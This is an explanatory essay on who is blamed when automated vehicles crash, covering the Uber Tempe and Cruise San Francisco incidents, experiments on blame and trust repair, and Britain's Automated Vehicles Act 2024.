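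Certification can also shift blame onto the human operator. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, no part of the machine has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians operating it could not have known about the fault, and the story became public only after months of inquiry. Elish therefore expects operators to become crumple zones mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, when an operator is visible and seems to have had a chance to act. These cases illustrate the idea but cannot show how common the pattern is.

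### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the investigation.

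| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but never identifies her as a pedestrian | About to look down, or just looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for a second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Does not apply emergency braking | Starts to steer |

The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It could not predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the impact of a crash it could no longer avoid.

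Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, while her phone streamed a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that would have prevented the crash.

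Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two operators to one. It rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision as contributing factors.

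The NTSB explicitly does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports from civil damages cases. Prosecutors do assign blame, but the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), whose letter explains the transfer, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and, according to Jones Day (2019), gave no further reasons. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

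Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. Newsday (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was a matter of time with a single operator in the car.

Elish's idea fits this case only partly. Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, because she could have prevented the death by looking up, which gave her more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had. Uber's policy also banned phone use. But Avery (2022) points out that decades of research had shown how badly people perform when a machine hands control to them. Uber could have expected some operators to stop watching and had removed the main safeguards against it, yet only Vasquez was prosecuted.

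### Whom people blame when control is shared

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had participants read about crashes involving a car with a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the second driver wrongly intervened and killed a pedestrian, and participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, human or machine.

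In other stories both drivers made a mistake, as in Tempe. The first failed to avoid the pedestrian, and the second failed to step in. Participants then blamed the human driver more than the automated one.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame on the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A dilemma between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
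| 4 | 375 | A mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | A mock newspaper article | 2.6 |

The first three studies combine ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death. Awad and Levine stress that the result held every time, but its size varied greatly. The fifth study is the best evidence about the public because it used a nationally representative US sample, and it found the smallest gap (95% interval roughly 0.9 to 4.3). Its participants gave the human and the machine each about two-thirds of the maximum blame.

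Later experiments help explain the extra blame. In TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that people blame a human more when that person merely had the option of taking control. In one survey, described in ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*, they asked 454 Americans about a fully autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, respondents found it easier to imagine the human preventing the injury.

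*People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, contradicts this pattern. It reports a study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver of a semi-autonomous car. The results may differ because of what the stories said about each party's mistakes. Awad and Levine found that people blamed the human more only when both the human and the machine had erred, and a story in which the error is mainly the automation's should shift blame towards the manufacturer. National differences could also matter.

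The way researchers ask about blame can also change the answer. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo studied whether people blame AI more when they see it as having a human-like mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that when participants saw the AI this way, those who had to divide blame between the parties blamed the company less, but those who rated each party separately did not. A survey that asks people to divide 100 points of blame can therefore make it look as if they blame the company less when they only blame the AI more.

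### Whether a human in charge protects the maker

In the second study by Awad and Levine, blame for the machine or its maker averaged 75.6 when the car drove alone and 59.5 when a human was supposed to monitor it, even though the machine made the same mistake in both cases. A carmaker could therefore limit the damage to its reputation by keeping a supervisor in the car, whether or not that person can do the job. This comparison comes from an online sample, and the nationally representative study did not repeat it.

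*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research finding that people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, partly because the humans seem to have less control. People still hold humans partly responsible even at high levels of automation.

Awad and Levine feared that juries would let carmakers off when a driver had also made a mistake. In August 2025, however, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment. The driver's share was twice Tesla's, which is consistent with the experiments, but the verdict shows that a driver's mistake does not always protect the carmaker from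 liability.

The effect on trust is less certain because these studies mainly measured blame. People who blame a crash on one careless driver have little reason to trust the car less, so they may keep overtrusting a system that nobody can supervise well. But drivers who learn that they will be blamed for a machine's mistakes may trust it less, and either become more attentive or refuse to use it.

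### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permission to run driverless cars in California after a crash that a human driver started. On the night of 2 October 2023, that driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

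Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had meant to show what happened through the video, without describing it, but that internet problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it. The firm found poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, rather than a plan to deceive them. Its findings should be treated with some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation.

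The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video about ten days after the crash.

| Date | Consequence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe cars, and misrepresented safety information |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars | Software that could move a car after a crash |
| June 2024 | $112,500 penalty from California's Public Utilities Commission | Withheld information |
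| September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | A false report to NHTSA |

Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine senior staff and laid off about a quarter of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

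The $2.1 million in penalties was all for what Cruise reported or left out, not for hitting or dragging the pedestrian. The DMV let Cruise keep operating while the agency knew only of the first impact, and suspended the company's permits less than two weeks after obtaining the full video. But the DMV learned of the dragging and the omission together, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the suspension. The dragging was a safety failure in its own right, since an attentive human driver would have known that something was wrong and stayed put. Regulators were also already uneasy, and in August the DMV had made Cruise halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

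Drawing conclusions from this record about anyone other than regulators would be speculative, because regulators' trust is not the same as the public's. Surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation, offer a rough check on public trust.

The share of US drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, just after the Tempe crash, and was still 71% the following January. There was no such rise after the Cruise crash, with the share at 68% in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. A death may frighten people nationwide more than a company's dealings with regulators do. But other crashes made news in both periods, and national surveys could miss a loss of trust in San Francisco.

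### Repairing trust

Experiments on trust between people suggest that deception does lasting damage. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow had people play a game over several rounds in which they could pass money to a partner, who could keep it or return a share. When a partner had been selfish but then behaved well, trust recovered. If the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and consistent good behaviour. By this account, Cruise could have recovered more easily from the dragging alone.

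Apologies help on average. *The Road to Forgiveness* (2010), a meta-analysis by Fehr, Gelfand and Nag, found a correlation of about 0.42 between receiving an apology and forgiving the person who gave it, which means apologies account for roughly 18% of the variation in forgiveness. But people can forgive someone without trusting them again. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues found in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004) that apologies worked better for failures of competence, while denials worked better for accusations of dishonesty, at least when evidence later supported the denial.

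Results for machines are weaker. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), Kox and colleagues had people work with a computer agent that failed to warn them of danger. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent's apology expressed regret, and adding an explanation strengthened the effect. In *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had a robot co-worker make repeated mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well and denials worked worst, but none fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

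A visible change of procedure may be more convincing than words because the organisation has to give something up. In *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (2005), Nakayachi and Watabe found that people trusted an organisation more if it volunteered for monitoring and penalties after a failure, but that the same measures did little when someone else imposed them. Uber made changes of this kind after the Tempe crash. It put a second operator back in each car, added a camera that alerts supervisors when an operator looks away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB judged that these steps began to address the safety problems, but that doesn't show whether the public noticed them.

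Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they cannot show whether repaired trust lasts for months. Some trust also returns without any attempt to repair it, as it did within minutes in the simulator drives by Kraus and colleagues. Recovery can be much slower after hundreds of deaths, as the polls on the 737 MAX show. Prompt disclosure does not guarantee that trust will recover, but it avoids adding a second grievance like the one Waymo faced when senators learned about its overseas agents.

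### Assigning responsibility in advance

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to establish, before anything goes wrong, who is responsible for a self-driving car. For each authorised car, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must be responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself but still has duties such as insuring it.

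The Act also requires the car to give the user-in-charge time to respond to a takeover request. The person's immunity ends when that time runs out or they take control. This gives courts a clear cutoff, though hard cases will remain, such as when a driver takes over promptly but has no safe option left.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so injured people do not have to wait for the dispute over blame to end. The 2024 Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt, and senior managers can also be liable. Inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, much as the NTSB does.

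The main parts of the Act depend on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026 and planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The Act's rules on blame have therefore had little testing in court.

BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* argues that freeing drivers from blame gives companies a strong incentive to work out safety in advance. It also notes that a company can avoid this by selling a system that falls short of the legal definition of self-driving, which leaves the driver responsible. The driver of a Level 2 car like the Xiaomi SU7 would still be responsible, so the Act could push some makers towards the kind of system that people supervise worst.

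Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies that run them. The poll appeared in June 2026, about two weeks after ABC13 Houston reported on new state rules for these vehicles in *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo cars had recently tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way and driven into floodwater, which may have strengthened these demands. People can want accountability whether or not they trust the cars, so the poll does not show that holding companies responsible would make more Texans willing to ride.
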